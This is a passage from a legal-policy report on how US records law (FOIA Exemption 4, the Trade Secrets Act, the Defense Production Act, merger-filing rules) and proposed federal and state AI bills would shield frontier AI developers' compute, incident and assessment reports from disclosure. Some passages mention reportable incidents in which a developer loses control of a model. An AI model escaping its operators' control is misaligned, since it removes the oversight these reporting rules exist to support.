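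An agency might also withhold other details because they would identify the filer. The Bureau of Prisons did this with drug quantities, expiry dates and delivery dates, and the D.C. Circuit demanded a specific explanation of how they could identify anyone. On remand, the bureau explained that outsiders could match delivery dates and lot numbers with public databases. The judge accepted this without requiring certainty that the matching would work. BIS could make a similar argument about a cluster's location or a run's start date, since so few companies would file. The argument would help only a filer that was keeping its identity private.

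### What the developer has already published

A developer cannot claim that a fact is confidential after publishing it, but courts apply this rule narrowly. In the Sixth Circuit's case, a watchdog asked the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned electricity company, for its records on two industry groups run by a law firm, McGuireWoods. One group displayed its members' logos on its website, so the judges held that the members' names were not confidential. The names of companies that had only considered joining remained protected. The watchdog also asked for TVA's policy with an insurer, AEGIS, and pointed out that similar policies were public. The judges rejected this argument because nobody had published the prices AEGIS put on TVA's own risks.

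By the same logic, Anthropic's general statement that most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26 operations would not remove protection for an exact figure. If Anthropic published the compute total for one model, it would lose protection for that total, but not for the dates of the run or the number of chips. An outside estimate, however accurate, should not affect protection, because the developer did not publish it.

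A developer can also share information with a limited group and still keep it confidential. The Sixth Circuit accepted that information was confidential even though the two industry groups had eight and sixteen corporate members, all bound by confidentiality rules. It contrasted this with an earlier case in which 265,000 families had received the information. An AI developer that shares its plans with a cloud provider, a chip supplier and an outside evaluator, all under contract, should therefore not lose confidentiality.

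Courts differ on whether to consider how a whole industry customarily treats information or only how the particular company does. In Argus Leader, witnesses from three retail chains and a trade association gave evidence about how the whole grocery industry treated its sales figures. The Justice Department's guidance accepts such evidence. But in March 2026 a federal judge in Washington ruled that the company's own practice matters, not the industry's, according to a digest of the case in FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). Under that view, OpenAI's decision to publish its record of pretraining loss could not weaken a rival's claim to keep its own record secret, and a developer that had been careless with its figures could not rely on the caution of others.

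### What a redacted copy would contain

Exemption 4 covers only information that an agency obtained from someone outside the government, so it does not cover analysis that officials write themselves. Copying or summarising a company's figures does not by itself remove the exemption, but the Sixth Circuit noted that information the agency has "substantially reformulated" may fall outside it.

If BIS calculated a developer's chip utilisation from its compute total, chip count and dates, a court would probably treat the result as the developer's information in another form, even though BIS produced it. Anyone who knew the utilisation, the type of chip and any two of those three inputs could work out the third. An official's opinion about which of ten developers poses the greatest security risk is different, because it is the agency's own judgement. A count of the reports received in a quarter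 is also different, and BIS would struggle to withhold it under Exemption 4, even though it could help rivals.

Other exemptions can protect an agency's own work. Exemption 5 covers internal memos that would be privileged in a lawsuit, and Exemption 1 covers classified information. FOIA Advisor reports that in April 2026 a judge allowed the Commerce Department to withhold proposals to add foreign companies to BIS's list of export restrictions, partly because disclosure would reveal intelligence targets and enforcement priorities. An assessment of AI developers that drew on intelligence might also be withheld.

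An agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and courts check whether it has. In June 2025 the D.C. Circuit sent a case back on this point even though the government had sworn to a line-by-line review, according to the Justice Department's *Rudometkin v. United States*. BIS therefore could not withhold a whole report just because it contained one secret number. At the least, it would probably have to release the standard questions, which officials wrote, and any safety policy the developer had already put online. If the form had a separate page for each cluster, even this limited release could let a rival work out the number of clusters by counting pages.

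### The harm requirement returns

Congress added the foreseeable-harm standard in 2016 because it thought agencies were overusing the exemptions. An agency may now withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if law prohibits disclosure. The Supreme Court did not consider this standard in Argus Leader, because the newspaper had made its request before the standard took effect.

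The Second Circuit was the first appeals court to apply the new rule to Exemption 4. Charles Seife, a science writer, had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for records on a muscular dystrophy drug made by Sarepta Therapeutics. The agency released more than 45,000 pages but redacted parts of the clinical studies. The FDA argued that Exemption 4 protected confidentiality itself. On that reading, any release would count as harm and the new rule would achieve nothing. The Second Circuit rejected the argument and held that the agency had to foresee harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests.

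The result is close to the "genuine harm" that Breyer had wanted, but the court did not demand much proof. A Sarepta executive swore that rivals could use the data to take research shortcuts, design their own trials and predict the company's next moves. Seife could have been right about the value of the data and still lost, because his own expert conceded that some of the results had a "small incremental value to competitors", and the judges did not require Sarepta to estimate its loss in dollars.

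A developer could similarly show a judge how a rival would use a threshold-crossing report to calculate utilisation or anticipate a launch. It would also have to explain why the harm was still likely when the request arrived. The Sixth Circuit protected TVA's insurance policy even after it had expired, because the insurer's judgements about risk remained useful while the power plants stayed the same. A developer could argue that figures revealing its utilisation also remain useful, but it could not argue this about a launch date once the launch had happened. A rival that was refused the information before the launch could file a new request afterwards.

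Routine details are easier to obtain. The Sixth Circuit ordered the release of emails about scheduling meetings and choosing a name for one of the industry groups, because TVA had not explained how releasing them could hurt the law firm. A developer's questions to BIS about filing deadlines would probably have to be released too.

The requester cannot win by showing that the information is important to the public. FDA reviewers had unanimously opposed approving Sarepta's drug before their superiors overruled them. The Second Circuit found that dispute concerning but held that FOIA makes no exception for public health. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* cites the documents Boeing submitted to have the 737 Max recertified after two crashes as an example of business records that matter greatly to public safety. If an AI developer's confidential test results showed that its model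 was dangerous, the danger alone would not override Exemption 4.

### The Tesla crash reports

The closest precedent for a threshold-crossing report is the March 2026 ruling on how companies treat their own information. In that case, the Washington Post sued the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for data from the reports that carmakers must file about crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Like an AI developer's notice, each crash report goes to a regulator because of a particular event and contains details of a technology that rivals would like to copy.

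Tesla argued that competitors could use the reports to judge how well each version of its system worked, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. The judge considered each data field separately. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that NHTSA could withhold Tesla's hardware and software versions and its written accounts of crashes, because releasing them would cause competitive harm. NHTSA had not shown that releasing the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, would cause such harm.

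Tesla did better than the other carmakers because it supplied its own evidence. Companies routinely ask NHTSA to keep information confidential. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), for instance, marks the pages to be protected as "Confidential Business Information". The judge held that such requests, and NHTSA's decisions to grant them, were not enough by themselves. Tesla's submission to the court supplied the missing evidence for some of its own data, but the judge found that NHTSA had wrongly redacted information from other manufacturers, according to FOIA Advisor. An AI developer would therefore be unwise to mark its report as confidential and leave the rest to the agency.

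The judge also followed earlier Washington rulings that require the kind of harm that would discourage others from giving the government similar information. This test does not fit mandatory reports well, because a company cannot lawfully refuse to file one. But a company can still answer as briefly as the law allows, and the test did not stop NHTSA from withholding the most sensitive fields.

### Field by field

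No court appears to have ruled on a threshold-crossing report. The forecasts below assume the developer has kept the information private and the agency has promised to do the same.

| Field | Best argument for withholding | Main weakness | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filer's name | It reveals an unannounced commercial project | A name must be commercial in itself | Uncertain; release likely if the company has announced the run |
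| Compute used or planned | It describes the development of a product for sale | The link to sales may be too indirect for the Ninth Circuit | Withheld in most courts |
| Dates | Planned dates amount to a business forecast | Little harm once the model is on sale | Withheld before launch, less certain afterwards |
| Cluster size | It reveals capacity, purchases and, with dates, utilisation | The owner may have announced it | Withheld unless published |
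| Cluster location | It could identify the filer or the supplier | The site is often public knowledge | Often released |
| Security measures | Rivals or thieves could exploit them | They describe protection, not trade | Probably withheld, perhaps under another exemption |
| Test results | They describe a product's strengths and weaknesses | Developers publish some of them | Unpublished results withheld |

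The forecasts for compute and cluster size depend on evidence of harm, which the developer can best provide. The forecast for security measures is less certain than their sensitivity might suggest, because a court could accept that a theft of model weights would ruin a company and still hold, as the D.C. Circuit did with the drug suppliers' names, that commercial consequences do not make information commercial. The agency could reply that courts have treated nuclear safety reports as commercial, or classify the details if their release would endanger national security.

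### When a cloud provider reports on its customer

The cases above mostly involve a company that submitted its own information. If a cloud provider reports that a customer's training run has crossed a threshold, the provider is the submitter, but many of the secrets belong to the customer. The wording of the leading cases leaves it arguable which company the test applies to. In Argus Leader, the Supreme Court referred both to the information's "owner" and to "the person imparting it". The Second Circuit asks whether "the person to whom it belongs" keeps the information secret, but it looks for harm to the submitter. Sarepta both owned and submitted its information, so the judges did not have to distinguish owner from submitter.

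The Second Circuit's test could hurt a developer whose provider files the report. Suppose the report gives the planned end date of the developer's training run, and a rival uses that date to bring forward its own launch. The developer would lose sales, but the provider might lose nothing. Read literally, the test would not count the developer's loss. The provider would have to show that it would suffer too, most plausibly because customers would leave if its filings exposed their plans.

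The Sixth Circuit's decision offers some support for that argument. TVA had received the industry groups' membership lists from McGuireWoods, so the judges treated them as the law firm's client lists and found that releasing them would harm the firm in a competitive market. A cloud provider could likewise claim a customer's name and rented capacity as its own sales information. A court might therefore protect a developer's name more readily in its provider's report than in the developer's own.

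The same reasoning creates a risk if the provider is less discreet than its customer. A provider might advertise that it has built a 100,000-chip cluster for a developer that would rather not discuss it. A court would then have to decide whether the provider's publicity had ended the secrecy of information that both companies could claim to own. A confidentiality clause in the cloud contract would help the developer by discouraging the publicity and by showing a court that the parties meant to keep the details private.

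The developer may not hear about the request. Before releasing business information, an agency normally notifies the submitter, here the provider, and asks for objections. In the workforce case, the Labor Department released the reports of every contractor that did not object. A provider with little interest in its customer's launch date might not reply in time. Developers could require providers to pass on any notice, and a reporting rule could require the agency to contact both companies.

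If the developer and the provider must each report the same run, the agency also has to redact both reports consistently. Otherwise a rival could request both and use the details left visible in one to fill the gaps in the other.

### Can an agency refuse to confirm that a report exists?

Redaction cannot hide the existence of a report, so an agency might instead refuse to say whether it has one, which lawyers call a Glomar response. Agencies use it most often in cases about national security or personal privacy, but also with other exemptions, according to OGIS (2024), the federal office that mediates FOIA disputes. According to FOIA Wiki, an agency may respond this way if confirming or denying that a record exists would itself cause harm that an exemption covers. If the requester sues, the agency must explain its reasons publicly in as much detail as it can.

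A privacy group asked the National Security Agency (NSA) for its communications with Google about encryption and cyber security, and the NSA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in 2012, according to *Elec. Privacy Info. Ctr. v. Nat'l Sec. Agency* (2014), a law journal note. The court relied on Exemption 3 and a statute that protects information about the NSA's activities, not on any commercial interest of Google's. The same reasoning would help BIS only if it had a suitable statute of its own.

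If BIS had to rely on Exemption 4 alone, it would need to show that the report's existence was itself confidential commercial information and that confirming it would foreseeably harm the filer. The case would be strongest for a start-up that had told nobody about its first large run, provided the court accepted the run as a commercial fact, while there would be almost no case for a leading developer that had announced it was training its next model. Judges do check that a refusal protects a specific interest. FOIA Advisor reports that in February 2026 a judge rejected the FBI's attempt to use privacy exemptions for records mentioning "Brent Tyler", because the name was an employee's pseudonym and no person's privacy was at stake.

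Refusing to confirm or deny that a report exists works only if the agency does it consistently. If BIS replied "no records" about companies that had not filed and refused to answer about the rest, each refusal would confirm that a report existed. BIS would have to refuse for every company, which would also conceal which companies had not filed.

A request that asked for all reports received in a given quarter, without naming a company, would be harder to refuse. The government has already announced its 2024 survey of AI developers, so admitting that it holds some answers would reveal little about any one developer. BIS might therefore have to acknowledge that it had reports and release whatever it could separate from the exempt parts, while still refusing to say whether a particular developer had filed one.

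## What do federal confidentiality statutes add?

Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold a report but does not require it to. Without other protection, a developer would have to trust every official who handled a request, under every future administration, to withhold the report. Other federal statutes remove much of that discretion. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to release most confidential business information, and a few narrower statutes protect everything in a particular kind of report, sometimes including the filer's name. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would give this fuller protection to only some of the documents it would require from developers.

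### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) is a criminal law that applies mainly to federal officers and employees. Besides trade secrets, it covers a company's processes, operations, style of work, equipment and confidential financial figures. An official who discloses such information without legal authority can face a fine and up to a year in prison, and must lose their job. An official who posted a developer's confidential chip count and training dates online would very likely be committing an offence.

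When no exemption covers a fact, FOIA requires the agency to release it, and officials commit no crime by doing so because FOIA authorizes the disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act therefore matters mainly for information that an agency could withhold under FOIA but might prefer to release. In *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the act covers at least everything that Exemption 4 covers. So if BIS concluded that Exemption 4 protected a compute total, it could not choose to release the total, whether to help researchers or because a new director favoured openness.

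That ruling came before Argus Leader widened Exemption 4 to cover private information whose release would do less damage. It is less certain that releasing such information is a crime, though the act's wording is broad enough to include it.

The act does little to protect the filer's name, even though "identity" is among the matters it lists. If a court decided the name was not commercial, Exemption 4 would not cover it. FOIA would then require BIS to release the name unless another exemption applied, and the release would be lawful.

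### Suing to stop a release

In Chrysler Corp. v. Brown (1979), the Supreme Court explained how a company can enforce the Trade Secrets Act. Chrysler sold vehicles to the government and therefore had to file reports on its workforce and its plans for hiring women and minorities. When people requested the records for one of its plants, the Defense Logistics Agency decided to release them, and Chrysler sued to stop the release.

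The Court rejected two of Chrysler's arguments. FOIA's exemptions do not forbid an agency to disclose anything, so Chrysler could not use them to block the release. The Trade Secrets Act does forbid disclosure, but as a criminal statute it gives companies no right to sue. However, a company can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act to have a court set aside an unlawful agency decision, including a decision to disclose information in violation of the Trade Secrets Act. Lawyers call this a reverse-FOIA suit because the company that supplied the information is trying to keep it secret.

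The government also argued that Labor Department regulations authorised the release. The Court held that a regulation can do so only if Congress gave the agency power to make it and the agency followed the proper procedure, including any public comment the law requires. The Labor Department's regulations did not meet these conditions. By the same reasoning, a policy of openness announced on BIS's website would not authorise disclosures that the Trade Secrets Act prohibits. But a new AI law might let a regulator publish reports when it thought publication was in the public interest, and a properly made rule under that law could authorise the release of a developer's figures. A developer would therefore need to check such a law's publication powers as well as its confidentiality clause.

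A reverse-FOIA suit is useful only if the company learns of the planned release before it happens. Agencies normally notify the submitter and ask for objections first because of Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan issued in 1987. If BIS rejected a developer's objections, it would have to give its reasons in writing and set a release date, leaving the developer some time to go to court.

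In that reverse-FOIA suit, the developer would have to prove that the agency's decision to release was unlawful or unreasonable. The judge normally considers only the evidence the agency had when it decided, so the developer usually could not add evidence in court, though Tesla did in the crash-report case. A sworn explanation of how rivals would use the figures therefore needs to go into the developer's first objection.

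Reagan's order instructs agencies but gives companies no enforceable rights of its own. It also doesn't protect them against an official who leaks a report or publishes it by mistake. A prosecutor could charge someone who leaked a report deliberately, but legal action can't undo the disclosure to competitors who have read it.

### Exemption 3

Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects. That statute must either leave the agency no discretion over whether to withhold, set particular criteria for withholding, or identify particular types of material to withhold.

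An agency relying on Exemption 3 has a much simpler case. It has to show that the other statute qualifies and that the record falls within it, but not that a training run is commercial or that the developer kept the figures private. Congress also left Exemption 3 out of the foreseeable-harm standard, so the agency does not have to predict harm from disclosure. For a threshold-crossing report, relying on Exemption 3 would remove most of the uncertainty over the filer's name and the Ninth Circuit's narrow view of what counts as commercial.

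The Trade Secrets Act does not qualify as a withholding statute under FOIA's Exemption 3. In the CNA case, the D.C. Circuit held that the act's categories were too broad and gave agencies too little guidance, so an agency has to rely on Exemption 4 instead. The agency might still argue that the act lets it avoid the foreseeable-harm standard, which does not apply when the law prohibits disclosure, but this is circular because the act does not prohibit a release that FOIA requires. Accepting the argument would also mean that almost nothing under Exemption 4 needed a showing of harm, which would be hard to reconcile with the Second Circuit's ruling on the Sarepta drug records.

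To qualify under Exemption 3, any statute enacted after the OPEN FOIA Act passed on 28 October 2009 must cite the exemption itself, 5 U.S.C. 552(b)(3). This rule makes new secrecy clauses easier to notice in long bills. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS already administers, complies by citing the exemption in its protection for export licence applications.

Courts disagree about whether a statute passed after 2009 can keep records secret under Exemption 3 if it does not cite the exemption, as a 2009 law requires. Both leading cases concerned a 2012 spending law that barred the federal firearms bureau from releasing data from its gun-tracing database but did not cite Exemption 3. In 2020 the Second Circuit protected the data, reasoning that the Congress of 2009 could not force later ones to use particular words. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in 2021 and applied the citation rule.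 An AI reporting law that omitted the citation might therefore keep a report secret from a requester who sued in New York but not from one who sued in California.

### The Defense Production Act

The 2024 BIS draft relied on an older statute, section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, which avoids the citation problem. In the text catalogued by AGORA, BIS promised that section 705(d) would protect all information companies submitted under the rule. Taken literally, the promise covered the opening email as well as the detailed answers, so it also covered the fact that a named company was planning a large run.

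Section 705 lets the government collect information from industry. Subsection (d) bars officials from publishing or disclosing that information if the president considers it confidential or if the person who supplied it asks for confidential treatment. Because the information does not have to be commercial, section 705(d) protects the filer's name considerably better than Exemption 4 does.

The government can lift the protection if the president determines that secrecy is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". This exception is narrower than a general public-interest test, so an administration could not use it simply because researchers wanted better data on AI training. But the act defines national defence to include homeland security and critical infrastructure as well as the military, and the BIS draft argued at length that AI models mattered to all of these. A president who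 believed that a developer's model threatened the power grid could plausibly use the exception to publish the model's test results, though publishing the developer's number of chips would be harder to justify.

Anyone who wilfully breaks the confidentiality rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The offence can apply to "any person", so it may reach contractors whom the Trade Secrets Act would not cover. It would not apply to an official who accidentally sent a report to the wrong address, because the disclosure would not be wilful.

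Section 705(d) was law long before 2009, so it does not have to cite Exemption 3, but a court would still have to decide whether it meets the exemption's other conditions. A requester could object that letting the president decide what is confidential sets no criteria. The Supreme Court had let the Federal Aviation Administration withhold safety reports under a statute that gave it this kind of open-ended discretion, and Congress tightened Exemption 3 in 1976 to stop agencies from using such statutes. The agency's answer would be stronger if the developer had asked for confidential treatment, because section 705(d) then forbids disclosure even if the president has not deemed the information confidential. A developer would be wise to make the request even if BIS had already promised to treat everything as confidential.

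When a cloud provider files the report, only the provider is entitled to make the request. Its customer would have to rely on the provider to ask or on BIS's general promise.

The subsection also does not define "disclosed", so it is unclear whether BIS could pass a developer's answers to the other agencies that commission its surveys. It does not address aggregate figures either. BIS's usual survey notice allows the bureau to share results outside government in aggregate form, which is fairly safe for an industry with thousands of firms. But at most 15 companies are above the thresholds, so one of them could learn a good deal about the others by subtracting its own figures from an industry total.

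Developers' answers to the January 2024 survey should still have this protection, because revoking Biden's order left the Defense Production Act in place. A new reporting programme based on section 705 would be less secure, because Congress has to renew that part of the act periodically. Information that a developer volunteers under the June 2026 order would qualify only if the government collected it under section 705. Otherwise, it would depend on Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act.

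### Lessons from merger filings

Premerger notices are a closer model for keeping an event report secret. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger above a set value must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days before completing it. Like threshold-crossing reports, these notices are required when a planned event is large enough, and competitors would profit from seeing them early.

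The confidentiality clause for premerger filings, 15 U.S.C. 18a(h), exempts everything in a filing from FOIA and separately forbids the agencies to make it public. The FTC treats even the existence of a filing as confidential. Companies that want to close a deal sooner can ask the agencies to end the waiting period early, but the law requires the agencies to publish a notice if they agree. Companies can therefore choose between closing sooner and keeping the filing secret. A law that made AI developers wait for approval could give them a similar choice.

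The clause has two main exceptions. The agencies may disclose material relevant to a court case or an administrative proceeding, so a company that fights the government over a merger risks exposing its plans. The clause also does not prevent disclosure to Congress. It has no exception for state governments, and in 1985 the Second and Fifth Circuits each held that the FTC could not give premerger filings to state attorneys general.

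The table compares these protections with the FOIA clause in the July FRONTIER Act, which is section 5(r).

| Provision | Information covered | Does it forbid officials to publish? | Main exception | Penalty it sets for officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act | Confidential business information held by federal agencies | Yes | Disclosure authorised by another law | Fine, up to a year in prison, dismissal |
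| Defense Production Act, section 705(d) | Information collected under section 705 | Yes | Secrecy would be contrary to national defence | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
| Premerger statute, 15 U.S.C. 18a(h) | Everything in a merger filing | Yes | Legal proceedings and Congress | None |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5(r) (not law) | Assessment materials given to the Under Secretary | No | None | None |

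### What the July FRONTIER Act would protect

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July 2026. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive most of the documents developers had to produce. Under the reporting duties in sections 4 and 5, a developer would have to register, publish safety documents, report incidents and, if large enough, pay for outside assessments, but would not have to give notice of each training run.

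Those assessments would contain some of the most sensitive material. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. It would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would send the Under Secretary and the developer, at the same time, a report on how the developer handles catastrophic risks. The assessments would cover models in internal use, so a report could describe a model the public did not know existed.

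Section 5(r) exempts these reports, their summaries and supporting materials from disclosure "under section 552 of title 5", which is all of FOIA. The premerger statute uses almost the same words, but Congress passed it in 1976, and a law passed now has to cite section 552(b)(3) to qualify under Exemption 3. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, section 5(r) would not qualify, and the Under Secretary would have to defend each redaction under Exemption 4. The Second Circuit would probably uphold it, since the clause cites FOIA and leaves little doubt about what Congress intended. Adding "(b)(3)" to the citation would remove the uncertainty.

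Some copies of an assessment would fall outside the clause even if a court upheld it. The clause covers materials "disclosed to the Under Secretary", but the bill also gives the Attorney General access to the unredacted report on request. If the Justice Department kept a copy, a requester could argue that section 5(r) did not protect it. State attorneys general could opt in to receive assessment reports. One subsection gives them a redacted copy, but another refers to the unredacted reports that assessors send to the Under Secretary. A federal FOIA exemption would not stop a request under a state records law. Congress dealt with both problems in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which cites Exemption 3 and shields companies' reports of cyber attacks from state and local records laws.

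Section 5(r) also does not forbid the Under Secretary from publishing an assessment voluntarily. A developer would have to rely on the Trade Secrets Act to prevent that. The act would probably protect figures on chips and spending, but it would give less protection to an assessor's opinion that a developer's safety team was too weak.

### Incident reports and internal models

The bill gives weaker protection to the reports required by section 4. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model. "Large" developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

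These summaries would be the closest equivalent to a threshold-crossing report. If a summary described a new risk from an unreleased model, a rival that obtained it could infer that the model was already running and capable enough to assess. The rival might also be able to tell which quarter the model arrived in by comparing two successive summaries.

Section 4(g) directs the Under Secretary to create a confidential channel for incident and risk reports, limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and guard against unauthorised access. These security rules are useful, but they contain no FOIA exemption. If someone requested the summaries, the Under Secretary would have to rely mainly on Exemption 4. The promise of a confidential channel would help by giving the developer an express assurance of privacy, but it would not make information about a safety problem commercial or prove that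 release would cause harm.

Members of the public could use the same channel to report incidents. Suppose a cloud engineer tells the Under Secretary that a developer lost control of a model on a particular cluster. Because the engineer is the submitter, the notice rules in Reagan's order might not require the agency to warn the developer before releasing the report. The engineer would have little reason to protect the developer's commercial interests. Other exemptions might keep the engineer's identity private.

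The bill's rules differ from one document to another:

| Document | Public version | Protection for the government's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety report on a new model | The developer publishes it, with redactions, by the time of release | Exemption 4 |
| Annual compliance audit | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy | Exemption 4 |
| Incident report | Anonymised, combined information goes to Congress each year | Exemption 4, with need-to-know access |
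| Summary of internal-use risks | None required | Exemption 4, with need-to-know access |
| Independent assessment | A very large developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy | Section 5(r), if its citation is sufficient |
| Registration statement | The Under Secretary publishes a list of filers | Exemption 4 for confidential business details |

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would have to name the developer and the model and describe the dangerous practice in reasonable detail. Section 5(r) would not cover it, because the order is not assessment material that someone disclosed to the Under Secretary. Any protection for the order would have to come from another provision of law.

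### Who decides what to redact?

The developer would make the first redactions to its own safety documents. Under section 4(f), it could remove trade secrets, details of its safeguards or cybersecurity, and information that might endanger the public or national security. It would have to describe and justify each type of redaction, keep the redacted information for at least five years, and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

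The government would therefore hold the passages that the developer had removed from its website, and section 5(r) would not protect them. A requester could ask for the unredacted copy the next day. The developer's redactions would help show that it kept the information private, but a court could still find that a passage about public safety was not commercial. The bill is also inconsistent about audits. Section 4(c) gives the Under Secretary access to a redacted audit report on request, while section 4(f) appears to require the developer to send the full version automatically.

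The permitted reasons for redaction are narrower than Exemption 4 in one respect, because both sections let a developer remove trade secrets but neither mentions the wider class of confidential commercial information. The bill does not define "trade secret". Many trade-secret laws define the term broadly enough to include a compute total, because its value comes partly from rivals not knowing it. The D.C. Circuit's definition for FOIA is much narrower and requires a close link to a production process. If a court borrowed that definition, a developer might have to leave a compute total in the public version of an assessment even though BIS could withhold the same figure from a FOIA requester. Adding confidential commercial information to the list would solve this problem for developers, but it would also let them redact much more.

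If section 5(r) took the whole assessment outside FOIA, requesters would also lose the ability they have under Exemption 4 to ask a judge to decide whether an agency has withheld too much. A journalist who doubted a redaction could only try to persuade the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general to start a review under section 5(j), which the Under Secretary would decide. The bill provides no equivalent review for redactions under section 4.

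### The public list of developers

Under Section 4(k), the Under Secretary would publish a list of registered large frontier developers, some of which might prefer to keep their registration secret. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Every correctly listed company must therefore have at least begun training such a model. Rivals could also infer that it had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years.

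A new name on the list would reveal the most. After the first year, a company would have 90 days to register once it met the conditions, so rivals would know roughly when it had qualified, but not which condition it had met last. It might have started its first large run that spring, or it might have passed 10^26 operations two years earlier and only now reached $1 billion in spending. The bill also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so being listed would not prove that any single stage of training had reached 10^26 operations.

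Small start-ups would get more privacy. Reaching 10^26 operations costs an estimated $96 million, as noted earlier, so a company could do it about ten times before spending $1 billion. A research company with almost no revenue could spend far more and still stay off the list. These are also the companies whose first large run would surprise rivals most.

Registration statements would contain more than the public list. A privately held developer would have to name everyone who owned at least 5% of it or had done so in the previous five years. The bill requires the Under Secretary to leave contact information off the public list, but it does not make clear whether the ownership details would appear there. A requester could ask for the full statement, and the developer would have to argue that its investors' identities were confidential commercial information.

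The safety reports would also reveal which models had crossed the threshold, because a developer would have to publish one whenever it released a model that used more than 10^26 operations. If it released a smaller-looking model without a report, rivals could infer that the model was below the threshold. Under this bill, outsiders could often have checked their guesses about which Claude models were above 10^26. A developer could hide which models were above the threshold by publishing the same kind of report for every model.

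### The later bills

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, which now competes with the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft. None of the three is law, and Hashim and colleagues mention no requirement in any of them to report individual training runs. Each proposal's design would still affect what information the government holds.

The revised FRONTIER Act keeps independent verification organisations, so a regulator would probably still receive assessments of unreleased models. If the revised Act repeats section 5(r) without citing Exemption 3, a requester could make the same challenge.

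Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. An application would reveal that a launch was near, and possibly the developer's target date, even if the regulator never asked about compute. The application's existence would therefore need to be kept secret, as the existence of a merger filing is. If Exemption 4 were the only protection, the applicant's name would still be open to the same argument about what counts as commercial.

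The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator's notes for the government could be agency records under FOIA even if they were written on the company's premises. Exemption 4 would not cover the evaluator's own opinions, just as it does not cover other official analysis. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 19 November 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and greater transparency among the bill's requirements, but not notice of training runs. The later draft's limits on inputs could still lead to a demand for compute figures.

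Another House bill, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), would instead direct the FTC to require public disclosure of information about models' training data and algorithms. If the FTC required developers to publish the number of training tokens, a leaked compute total would reveal more.

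## How do state and European rules protect the same information?

FOIA binds only federal agencies. A state's own public-records law governs who can see what a developer files with that state, and the Supreme Court's reading of "confidential" in Argus Leader is not binding there. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law that exempts certain filings from records requests, but none requires notice of a training run. The European Union requires notice at a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission must publish a list of the models covered.

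### What developers file with the states

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the changes in that version brought the act closer to California's law but kept some marked differences. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as modelled largely on the California and New York laws.

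All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of their duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Large developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Like the summaries in the July FRONTIER Act, these could reveal that an unreleased model exists, but they need not mention how much compute it took to train.

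Every frontier developer, large or not, must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. The report gives the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. In all three states, unauthorised access to model weights is a reportable incident in its own right only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might have nothing to report if a rival copied its weights.

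When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with the release date, supported languages, intended uses and similar facts. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. The report need not include total compute, training dates or the number of chips.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a training run | None | None | None |
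| Registration | None | Large developers, renewed every two years | Large developers, renewed every year |
| Public list of registered developers | None | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Exempt from records requests | Exempt | Exempt |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Exempt | Exempt, but the clause cites the wrong section | Exempt |
| Audit papers held by the state | No audit required | No audit required | Unredacted reports and working papers exempt |

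### How far the state exemptions reach

California's Office of Emergency Services can refuse a request for an incident report without showing that the report is commercial or that its release would hurt anyone, as a federal agency can under Exemption 3. The clause that allows this, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also covers reports from whistleblowers. California's constitution requires the legislature to justify limits on public access with written findings, and CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) notes that the bill included them.

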